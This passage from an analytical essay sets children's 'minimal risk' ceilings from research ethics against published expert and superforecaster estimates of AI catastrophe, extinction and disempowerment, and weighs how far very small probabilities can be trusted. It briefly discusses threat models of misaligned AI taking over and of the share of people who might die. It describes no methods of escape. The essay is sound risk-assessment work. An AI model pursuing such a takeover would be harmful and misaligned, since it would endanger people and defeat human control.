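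None of the wordings above clearly prevents this. They work for war because a board can use the lives of children outside the war zone as the standard. An AI catastrophe would threaten children in every country, including those who are healthy, safe and happy. The remedy is to leave the hazard under review out of the baseline. Binik's defence gives a principled reason to do so, since daily risks set the standard only if they are part of a reasonable trade. The comparison is meant to test whether the risk from AI is part of such a trade, so nobody can assume it at the start.

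Nuclear war raises the same difficulty. Children have lived with that danger for generations, and counting it would raise the ceiling by whatever probability we assigned to it. Car trips and sport are better comparisons because parents choose them, can refuse them and largely approve of them.

### What boards, parents and the public accept

In 2004 Shah, Whittle and colleagues, in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, published the survey of board chairs that had divided almost evenly over MRI. They telephoned the chairs between May and August 2002, and 188 of the 224 who were eligible took part. The chairs classified procedures performed on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. (The weekly blood draws in the survey lasted six months, not six weeks as the Institute of Medicine reported.)

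In one item, researchers would give a child a single dose of an antibiotic that had a 1 in 100,000 chance (10 per million) of killing the child and no other side effects. Only 7 per cent of chairs called this minimal risk, 30 per cent called it a minor increase over minimal risk, and 59 per cent called it more than a minor increase. A board can't approve research in that last category by itself if the child gains nothing from it.

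Shah and colleagues put the risk to a child of one rush-hour drive across town at the same 1 in 100,000, so they thought this majority had misjudged the risk. That figure is too high for an ordinary drive. A child who made one such trip on each of 180 school days would run a yearly risk of 1,800 per million, about 160 times the rate calculated from NHTSA's counts. A year later, a team that included Wendler, who had also worked on the chairs' survey, put the risk of an even more dangerous trip at only 0.6 per million for children of this age. The antibiotic is about 17 times riskier than that trip, so the chairs who refused to call it minimal risk were closer to the later data than Shah and colleagues were.

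Some chairs also applied the relative interpretation that the Institute of Medicine rejected. Eleven rated a spinal tap as minimal risk for sick children who had already had many, while four did so for healthy children. The difference is small but statistically significant.

Parents answer very differently depending on how a researcher describes the risk. Relias Media's *Are parents willing to allow children to participate in clinical research?* reports a study by Wendler and a colleague of 81 pairs of parents and children, all already in clinical care or treatment trials for asthma or cancer. If research offered the child no benefit and carried a one-in-a-million chance of death, 18 per cent of parents would agree to it. If it instead carried "the same risks as riding in a car", 93 per cent would. Among the children, 42 per cent would accept the one-in-a-million chance.

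Wendler took this to mean that many parents preferred the more dangerous option, because many car trips carry a risk above one per million. But his own team's figures put even the riskier trip at 0.6 per million for a child of 14 or under, so the parents may have chosen the safer option, though probably not by calculation. They accepted a familiar activity, as Binik would expect. Their answers give little reason to think that they would accept the same risk from something unfamiliar.

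In the summer of 2020, Wendler and two colleagues surveyed an online panel representative of the US population and received 1,658 responses. Each person read one of four scenarios that varied the risk to the child and the value of the research. According to Relias Media, 84.5 per cent said it can be appropriate to expose children to risk in research that might help others, and the rest said it never is. About 61 per cent would accept somewhat higher risks for a larger benefit, such as a possible cure for cancer.

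About half of the respondents in this survey supported research with a 1 per cent chance of death for children with short life expectancies, a finding the American Academy of Pediatrics also reports. That is 1,000 times the risk of the antibiotic that most board chairs refused. The comparison overstates the gap between boards and the public, because a dying child has fewer years to lose than a healthy 11-year-old.

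Only a quarter of respondents would enrol their own child, half the share who expressed support, so many of those supporters would have left the risk to other families. Parents cannot opt their children out of the risk from AI, which reaches every child, so the willingness to enrol one's own child is the more relevant figure.

### If AI benefits the child

All of this assumes that the child gains nothing. If AI brings today's children longer lives and better health, section 46.405 is the closer match. SACHRP describes a sliding scale for that section, on which the acceptable risk rises with the probability and size of the expected benefit.

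Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists selected for accurate short-term forecasts) about such benefits under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects US life expectancy, now 79 years, to be 85 in 2100 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. In the forecasts, annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 1.65 million in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress.

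A rough calculation shows how much this changes the limit. Take an eight-year-old who would live to 85 with slow progress and to 95 with rapid progress, and suppose that any catastrophe would kill the child at once. Slow progress leaves the child 77 more years and rapid progress 87. If *p* is the extra risk of death that comes with rapid progress, the two paths give the same expected number of years when:

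(1 − *p*) × 87 = 77, so *p* ≈ 0.115

The child would break even at a risk of about 115,000 per million, or 11.5 per cent, which is roughly 10,000 times the yearly risk of car travel. If rapid progress added only one year of life, the break-even risk would still be about 13,000 per million. Whether AI counts as an activity that benefits the child therefore matters far more than which car figure is used.

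The calculation favors AI in several ways. It assumes today's child gets the whole gain forecast for 2100, when the child would be 82. It also counts a year of life at 90 as equal to a year at nine, and few parents would accept a one-in-nine chance of losing a child now for ten more years at the end of a long life. The 95-year forecast is a median, so a catastrophe that forecasters thought possible but unlikely would hardly change it, and anyone using the forecast still has to subtract that risk. But a catastrophe that came decades later would take fewer years from the child, which would raise the break-even point.

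AI would struggle to meet the other conditions in Section 46.405. The balance of benefit and risk must be at least as good for the child as that of the available alternatives. Slow progress is one alternative, and in the forecasts it already brings six of the 16 extra years. A slower path that kept most of the health gains at a much lower risk would be better for the child, and the riskier path would then fail this condition, however large its benefits.

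SACHRP also wants boards to judge each procedure separately, so that the benefits of a useful treatment can't justify a dangerous extra scan. By that rule, if the health gains came mainly from specialised medical systems and the catastrophic risk from attempts to build AI that outperforms people at everything, the gains could not justify the risk. Developers may reply that the most general systems will make the most important medical discoveries. That is a factual dispute, and SACHRP puts the burden of proof on the researcher. It also asks for a body of evidence, such as data from adults or animals, and rules out hunches. Forecasts of life expectancy in 2100, like estimates of catastrophe, are expert opinion.

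The benefit also has to reach the child who bears the risk. Many of the forecasters expected life expectancy to rise unevenly across incomes, and some doubted that new treatments would do much for tuberculosis or malaria where health systems are poor. In the median forecast, the world's average life satisfaction barely rises, from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040, whether progress is slow or rapid.

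Sick children have the most to gain from AI. SACHRP gives the example of an early cancer drug trial in children, which a review board might approve despite serious risks if other treatments had already failed. A child with an incurable disease might reasonably run a considerable risk for the chance that AI finds a cure, while a healthy child can expect another 77 years without AI's help. A review board could enrol the sick child and turn away the healthy one, but AI development exposes both to the same risk of catastrophe.

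Wendler has argued for a less tangible benefit, that helping a valuable project makes a child's life better even if the child is too young to understand it, as with infants in the trials that led to a rotavirus vaccine. Binik replies with the example of a sleeping baby who is photographed by chance at a protest march and whose picture helps the cause. If neither the baby nor the parents ever find out, it is hard to see how the baby's life has gone better. Wendler himself thinks that this kind of benefit is small and can justify only low risks, so it would not justify AI risks above the ceiling.

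## Choosing a published estimate of AI catastrophe

For a healthy child of 14 or under, the ceilings on the risk of death range from 0.015 per million for an average car trip to 17.3 per million for a year of traffic. Published estimates of AI catastrophe range from 1 per million to 250,000 per million. These estimates differ partly because people disagree about AI, but a good deal of the difference arises because they were asked about different periods and harms.

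### An expert panel in 2026

The most useful recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the institute asked the panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. With today's population, that means more than 800 million deaths. Panel members gave separate answers for a world in which AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and one in which it progresses rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

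| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% (800 per million) | 1% (10,000) | 2% (20,000) |
| Rapid | 1% (10,000 per million) | 5% (50,000) | 10% (100,000) |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for the two later dates and by more than twelve for 2030. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10 per cent threshold, as some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into passing protective laws first.

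The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert's estimate was 15 per cent by 2100, compared with 10 per cent for AI alone. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all such risk to AI if progress is rapid and roughly 30 per cent if it is slow. The experts who attributed the largest shares to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. On that view, a pandemic that terrorists designed with a chatbot's help might count as an AI catastrophe. A forecaster who would attribute the same pandemic to terrorism would give a lower figure for AI while expecting just as many deaths.

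These estimates suit a comparison with minimal risk because the harm is death, the definition sets a minimum share of people killed, and the estimates cover three time horizons. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's written account gives catastrophe medians for experts but not for superforecasters, and it has no figure for progress between slow and rapid. Its next survey, in June and July, covered the benefits of AI, not catastrophe.

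### Slow and rapid progress

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's researchers used scenarios with the same names, plus a moderate one, in a survey about the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives their full wording. All three describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay.

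| Field | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Does about half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms it |
| Research | Writes good literature reviews but rarely solves a hard problem in a new way | Makes rapid improvements in automated labs, with human assistants | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
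| Driving | Cannot drive everywhere a person can | Can drive anywhere a person can | Is 99.9% safer than human drivers, and can leave the road |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Load one in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

No real year will fit one column exactly, so Karger and colleagues had forecasters imagine a group of experts at the end of 2030 who pick the scenario that fits best overall.

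By late 2026, AI had gone beyond the slow scenario in software and research. AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. Their physical skills are further behind, and driverless taxis still can't go everywhere a human driver can. Overall, AI progress is closest to the moderate scenario, with mathematics nearer to the rapid one and robotics nearer to the slow one.

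Four years remain before the end of 2030. Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, only a judge who gave robotics a lot of weight would choose the slow scenario as the best match. The 0.08 per cent estimate therefore applies to a scenario that probably won't happen. It is still useful as a deliberately low estimate, because if it exceeds a ceiling, the estimates for faster progress will too.

The panel has also been slow to expect progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would be able to complete, 80 per cent of the time, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research organisation METR credited an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3.1 hours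 on the same measure.

### The superforecasters of 2022

The lowest of these estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in AI and other fields. Participants wrote down their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages. Because nobody can score forecasts for 2100 until then, the organisers rewarded participants on the long-range questions for predicting other participants' forecasts well.

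The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at 0.01 per cent by 2030 (100 per million) and 2.13 per cent by 2100. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than 10 per cent of people within five years. The superforecasters' median estimates for human extinction caused by AI were 0.0001 per cent by 2030 (1 per million) and 0.38 per cent by 2100.

The AI experts in the tournament gave a higher median probability of extinction by 2100, at 3 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives 95 per cent intervals of 0.10 to 0.75 per cent for the superforecasters and 0.49 to 10 per cent for the AI experts. These intervals show how much each median might have changed if the organisers had recruited different people, not how uncertain anyone was about AI. The superforecasters' narrow interval is therefore not evidence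 that they were right.

The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and superforecasters now expect AI to develop faster than they did then. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of artificial general intelligence by 2070 was 13 per cent. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the institute's panel would agree such AI existed before 2100, and expected it in 2047 if it came at all. That implies a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2047. The 2022 definition covered all human labour and the 2026 one only non-physical work, but the gap between the forecasts is too wide for this difference to explain all of it.

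This matters because the superforecasters' estimates of the danger depended on how soon they expected advanced AI. When the organisers told them to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. If the same people answered again today, their figures would probably be higher. One sign is that their estimate of 2.13 per cent for a catastrophe by 2100, covering every pace of progress, is almost the same as the 2 per cent that the 2026 experts gave assuming slow progress.

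Forecasters with accurate records can also give high estimates. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, separately put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend.

### Sceptics and worriers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project that the institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the organisers found through the funder's staff and the effective altruism movement. All 22 read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for questions that would be settled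 by 2030 and might change their minds.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The median concerned participant gave 25 per cent. After eight weeks, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so neither lack of effort nor misunderstanding explains the remaining gap.

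Both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for a very advanced AI. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

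The sceptics' figure of 0.12 per cent is low largely because of the deadline and the definition of the harm. They gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40 per cent for the concerned group. When the organisers asked how likely it was that more than 60 per cent of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100, the median was 1 per cent for the sceptics and 32 per cent for the concerned group. Broadening the question in this way raised the sceptics' figure about eightfold and the concerned group's by little more than half. A parent who wants to know whether a child will survive should therefore not treat 0.12 per cent as the sceptics' estimate of the child's risk.

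### Surveys of researchers and safety leaders

The survey by Grace and colleagues was far larger, with 2,778 participants who had published in leading AI venues. In October 2023, each researcher received one of three versions of a question about extinction, assigned at random. The 1,321 people who answered the first version gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent.

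This version had no deadline, so converting its result to a yearly risk requires assuming one. Another version limited the question to the next 100 years, and its median was also 5 per cent. A third asked about extinction or disempowerment resulting specifically from human inability to control AI systems. That is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so its probability should be lower, yet the median was 10 per cent. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording affected the answers by as much as a factor of two.

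All the respondents also assumed that someone builds AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects. The median for "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction, was again 5 per cent, but the mean was only 9 per cent.

People who work on catastrophic risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees, who were leaders in AI safety and related fields, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and their mean was 34 per cent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Most of these people had chosen their careers because they thought the risk was high.

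The summit question did not mention AI. Most attendees presumably had AI in mind, but one wrote that most of their probability of extinction came from later effects, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Another put the probability of extinction below 10 per cent and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. The 25 per cent is therefore an upper bound, possibly a loose one, on how much the median attendee thinks AI will reduce a child's chances of survival.

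In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of an AI catastrophe within ten years at over 10 per cent. This is one person's judgement, but Hubinger works at a leading AI company. The estimate also covers a period that matters for today's children, because much of it falls within their childhood, whereas a group that gives 10 per cent by 2100 may expect most of the danger to come after they have grown up.

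### When a million deaths is a catastrophe

In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. This estimate is much closer to the panel's figure for rapid progress by 2030 than the apparent, roughly twentyfold difference suggests.

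The estimate comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Delphi study of 272 experts run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. This one covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from false information to weapons. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the mean probability of the highest level of harm by 2030 was 21.5 per cent if governments and companies took no new precautions, and 12 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective ones. For AI that pursues unintended goals, it was about 17 per cent without new precautions and 9 per cent with them.

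The top level, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide, so an expert could give a high probability without expecting anyone to die. The estimates were 12.8 per cent for false information and 12 per cent for environmental harm even with precautions.

The $100 billion threshold is not especially high. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects $70 billion a year by 2031 if AI progress is rapid. Losses at that rate would pass the threshold in less than two years.

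In discussing the gap, Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030 from forecasting tournaments, and point out that the tournaments' threshold was about 800 million deaths, while their own was one million. A million people is roughly one in 8,000 of the world's population, so a given child would very probably survive a catastrophe of this kind. Saeri and colleagues also warn against adding up the 24 risks, because one disaster could count under several of them. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

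The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives equally high numbers when the threshold is low. In 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. The superforecasters' low figures in 2022 came partly from doubts about how large a disaster could get.

### Extinction or mass death

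A child can die in a catastrophe that humanity survives, so an extinction estimate leaves out some of the child's risk. How much it leaves out depends on the forecast's end date. In 2022, superforecasters estimated that a catastrophe was 100 times as likely as extinction by 2030, but less than six times as likely by 2100.

Estimates that include disempowerment may overstate the risk of death. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that if AI took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and that humanity would go extinct about a quarter of the time. If half would die, a 10 per cent chance of takeover would mean a 5 per cent chance of death for a child. Someone who expected a more peaceful takeover would put the child's risk much lower.

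The threshold of 10 per cent of people killed within five years avoids both problems. It includes extinction, and it means that a typical person has at least a one-in-ten chance of dying if the event happens. Converting the estimate to a risk for one child still requires an assumption, because the share killed could be anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent. The Delphi threshold sets no minimum chance of death, because financial loss alone can meet it.

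### Conditional or unconditional

The panel's estimate of 10 per cent by 2100 assumes rapid progress. Progress may not be rapid, so this isn't the overall chance that a child born today will live through an AI catastrophe. Estimating that chance requires weighting the risk in each scenario by how likely the scenario is.

Karger and colleagues report some rough weights. In mid-2025 the average expert predicted that, at the end of 2030, 29.8 per cent of the institute's panel would call progress slow, 47.9 per cent moderate and 22.3 per cent rapid. These are shares of a future vote, and using them as probabilities is a simplification. If *m* is the unknown risk with moderate progress, the overall risk by 2100 is:

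(0.298 × 2%) + (0.479 × *m*) + (0.223 × 10%)

If *m* is between 2 and 10 per cent, the total is between 3.8 and 7.6 per cent. The same calculation for 2030 gives 0.29 to 0.73 per cent. Averaging medians like this is only approximate. The weights also predate the advances of 2026, so the slow scenario probably has too much weight. If so, the unconditional estimate should be towards the upper end of these ranges or above them.

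Review boards have a reason to prefer the conditional figures, because they consider what would happen to the child if the study went ahead. They do not discount a drug's side effects because the researchers might fail to make the drug. Someone deciding whether companies should pursue rapid progress can likewise subtract the estimate for slow progress from the estimate for rapid progress. The difference is 8 percentage points by 2100 and 0.92 by 2030. Speed itself may not account for all of the difference, because a world with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition between companies, or weaker laws.

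Conditional forecasts also go out of date more slowly. AI proofs of famous conjectures are evidence that progress will be rapid, but they are weaker evidence about how dangerous rapid progress would be.

### Median or mean

The median is the middle answer, so a few extreme answers hardly move it. The mean can be several times higher, as it was for the researchers in 2023. In the first stage of the tournament, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9 per cent. The group had fewer than 90 members, so that answer alone raised the mean above 0.24 per cent, more than 2,000 times the group's final median.

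If a parent trusts all the experts equally, the parent's probability should be the mean of their estimates, because even a one-in-ten chance that the pessimists are right is a risk to the child. However, the mean gives full weight to careless answers. Some participants in the tournament complained that teammates gave a higher probability of the same event happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

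Medians are better for testing whether even low estimates exceed the ceiling, because they understate how worried most of these groups are. The panel's estimates for slow and rapid progress are the best main figures. The superforecasters' estimate of 100 per million by 2030 is the lowest that includes mass death short of extinction, and their estimate of 1 per million is the lowest of all.

The table lists the estimates from low to high. All are medians except the Delphi figure, which is a mean, and Hubinger's, which is one person's view. "Mass death" means that more than 10 per cent of people die within five years.

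| Who and when | Harm | Period and condition | Probability | Per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2030 | 0.0001% | 1 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Mass death | By 2030 | 0.01% | 100 |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Mass death | By 2030, slow progress | 0.08% | 800 |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or collapse of civilisation | By 2100 | 0.12% | 1,200 |
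| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Mass death | By 2050, slow progress | 1% | 10,000 |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Mass death | By 2030, rapid progress | 1% | 10,000 |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Mass death | By 2100, slow progress | 2% | 20,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Mass death | By 2100 | 2.13% | 21,300 |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% | 30,000 |
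| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Mass death | By 2050, rapid progress | 5% | 50,000 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No deadline | 5% (mean 16.2%) | 50,000 |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Mass death | By 2100, rapid progress | 10% | 100,000 |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI catastrophe | Within ten years | Over 10% | Over 100,000 |
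| Concerned experts, 2023 | Extinction or collapse of civilisation | By 2100 | 20% | 200,000 |
| Delphi experts, late 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | By 2030, dangerous capabilities, no new precautions | 21.5% | 215,000 |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | By 2100 | 25% (mean 34%) | 250,000 |

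## How far very small probabilities can be trusted

The ceilings are expressed in chances per million. Comparing them with estimates of AI catastrophe is of little use if the people estimating can't tell one in a thousand from one in a million. An experiment attached to the 2022 forecasting tournament gives good reason to worry that they can't.

### One question in two formats

The tournament's organisers also asked 912 college graduates its questions about extinction. Answering in percentages, the median graduate put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent from any cause and 2 per cent from AI. Both estimates fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

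The organisers then gave the same people a different form, which listed ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the *X* in "1 in *X*". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million and the median for AI to 1 in 30 million, according to Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

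The AI answer fell by a factor of 600,000, from 20,000 chances per million to 0.033, although the new form contained no information about AI. The strict ceiling for a car trip is 0.06 per million. The first answer is more than 300,000 times that ceiling and the second is about half of it, even though the ceiling covers one trip and the estimate covers the rest of the century.

The experiment changed both the format and the list of examples, so it can't separate their effects. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the least likely examples, and several people then chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger thinks these people may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may have wanted to express that the risk is very low. Either way, their answers depend on where the list stopped, so 1 in 30 million, like 2 per cent, is not a measurement of the risk.

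Percentages can distort answers in the other direction. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15 per cent. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers of the "1 in *X*" format may mistake a bigger denominator for a bigger risk, so that 1 in 700 looks more likely than 1 in 500. Using a fixed denominator, such as chances per million, avoids this mistake.

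When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, doubts that the researchers' 5 per cent has the same problem. She argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a researcher who believed 0.0001 per cent but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. But the public's median was also 5 per cent before it fell to 1 in 15 million, so people evidently can write 5 and later accept a tiny probability.

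Grace's better evidence is that researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to, or slightly higher than, those given by researchers who had thought little about them. Anyone who thinks about extinction for years will come across the odds of rare events. If seeing those odds were enough to lower people's estimates, these researchers' estimates should already have fallen.

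Researchers can test question formats on events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger described early results from a few hundred people in which some formats produced more accurate answers than others. It is harder to establish whether the format that works best for lightning also works best for AI catastrophe.

### The tournament's record so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* assesses participants' accuracy on them. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a statistically insignificant difference. Educated members of the public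 scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. This is a reason to give the public's estimates less weight than the forecasters', in either format.

Both groups of forecasters underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
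| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four surprises came from AI improving faster than forecasters expected, so they are closer to one mistake than to four. This mistake matters because the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction depended partly on expecting advanced AI to be a long way off. They weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

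Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that predicts no change will score well on questions about catastrophes until one happens.

Accuracy on near-term forecasts had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. People who thought extinction likely had forecast about as well as people who thought it very unlikely. The record therefore doesn't favour the high estimates or, despite the superforecasters' reputation, the low ones.

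A set of 38 questions is also too small to test anyone's accuracy at probabilities as low as the ceilings. A forecaster who says "one in a million" about events that actually happen one time in a thousand would probably get through all 38 without a visible error. A literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, cited in *Is it so much to ask*, found no good data on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting.

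### When the argument may be wrong

Suppose a forecaster handles small numbers perfectly and calculates that the risk of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that it would be naive to adopt that figure. The calculation gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound, and the argument might not be. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

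P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument behind it is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. Nearly all the risk therefore comes from a possible mistake, and the careful work behind the original figure has almost no effect on the total.

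A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is a reasonable assumption. Ord and his co-authors cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the chance of a disaster that would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year of operation. But the analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

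The collider analysis turned out to have a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural collisions have not destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would be here to observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument for safety does not necessarily mean that the activity is dangerous.

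The lowest AI estimate is the superforecasters' 1 per million for extinction by 2030. Imagine that it rests on an argument that AI won't be capable enough by then and that killing everyone is very hard anyway. Give that argument a 5 per cent chance of being unsound, and suppose that extinction by 2030 would then have a probability of 1 in 1,000:

(0.000001 × 0.95) + (0.001 × 0.05) ≈ 0.000051

The result is 51 per million, about fifty times the original estimate. Both inputs are made up, but a 5 per cent doubt seems modest for people who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 per cent chance before it happened.

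A superforecaster could object that 1 per million was a judgement that already included self-doubt, and that adding more would count the doubt twice. That may be right, and forecasts do differ from a physicist's calculation in this way. But the objection requires a strong assumption. If the forecaster has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about how AI will develop, the overall figure can stay at 1 per million only if the risk of extinction is below 20 per million even when the forecaster is wrong.

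The same arithmetic shows what is needed to establish that the risk from AI is within a ceiling. Suppose someone argues that AI has practically no chance of killing a given child in the coming year, and suppose the argument has a 5 per cent chance of being unsound. For the child's overall risk to stay under the 11.3 per million of a year's car travel, the risk if the argument is unsound must be below 226 per million. For the overall risk to stay under 0.06 per million, it must be below 1.2 per million. I find it hard to see how anyone could support a figure that low.

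Physicists reduce this kind of doubt by adding independent arguments. Ord and colleagues describe a study that gives three arguments for why black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would not be dangerous. The first is that any black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would then have been dangerous long ago. If that is wrong too, the survival of dense stars shows that black holes which could consume the Earth quickly don't form. An optimist about AI could also offer several arguments, such as limited abilities, harmless goals and strong human defences. These are less independent than the physicists' arguments, because a system much more capable than expected might also be harder to train and to stop.

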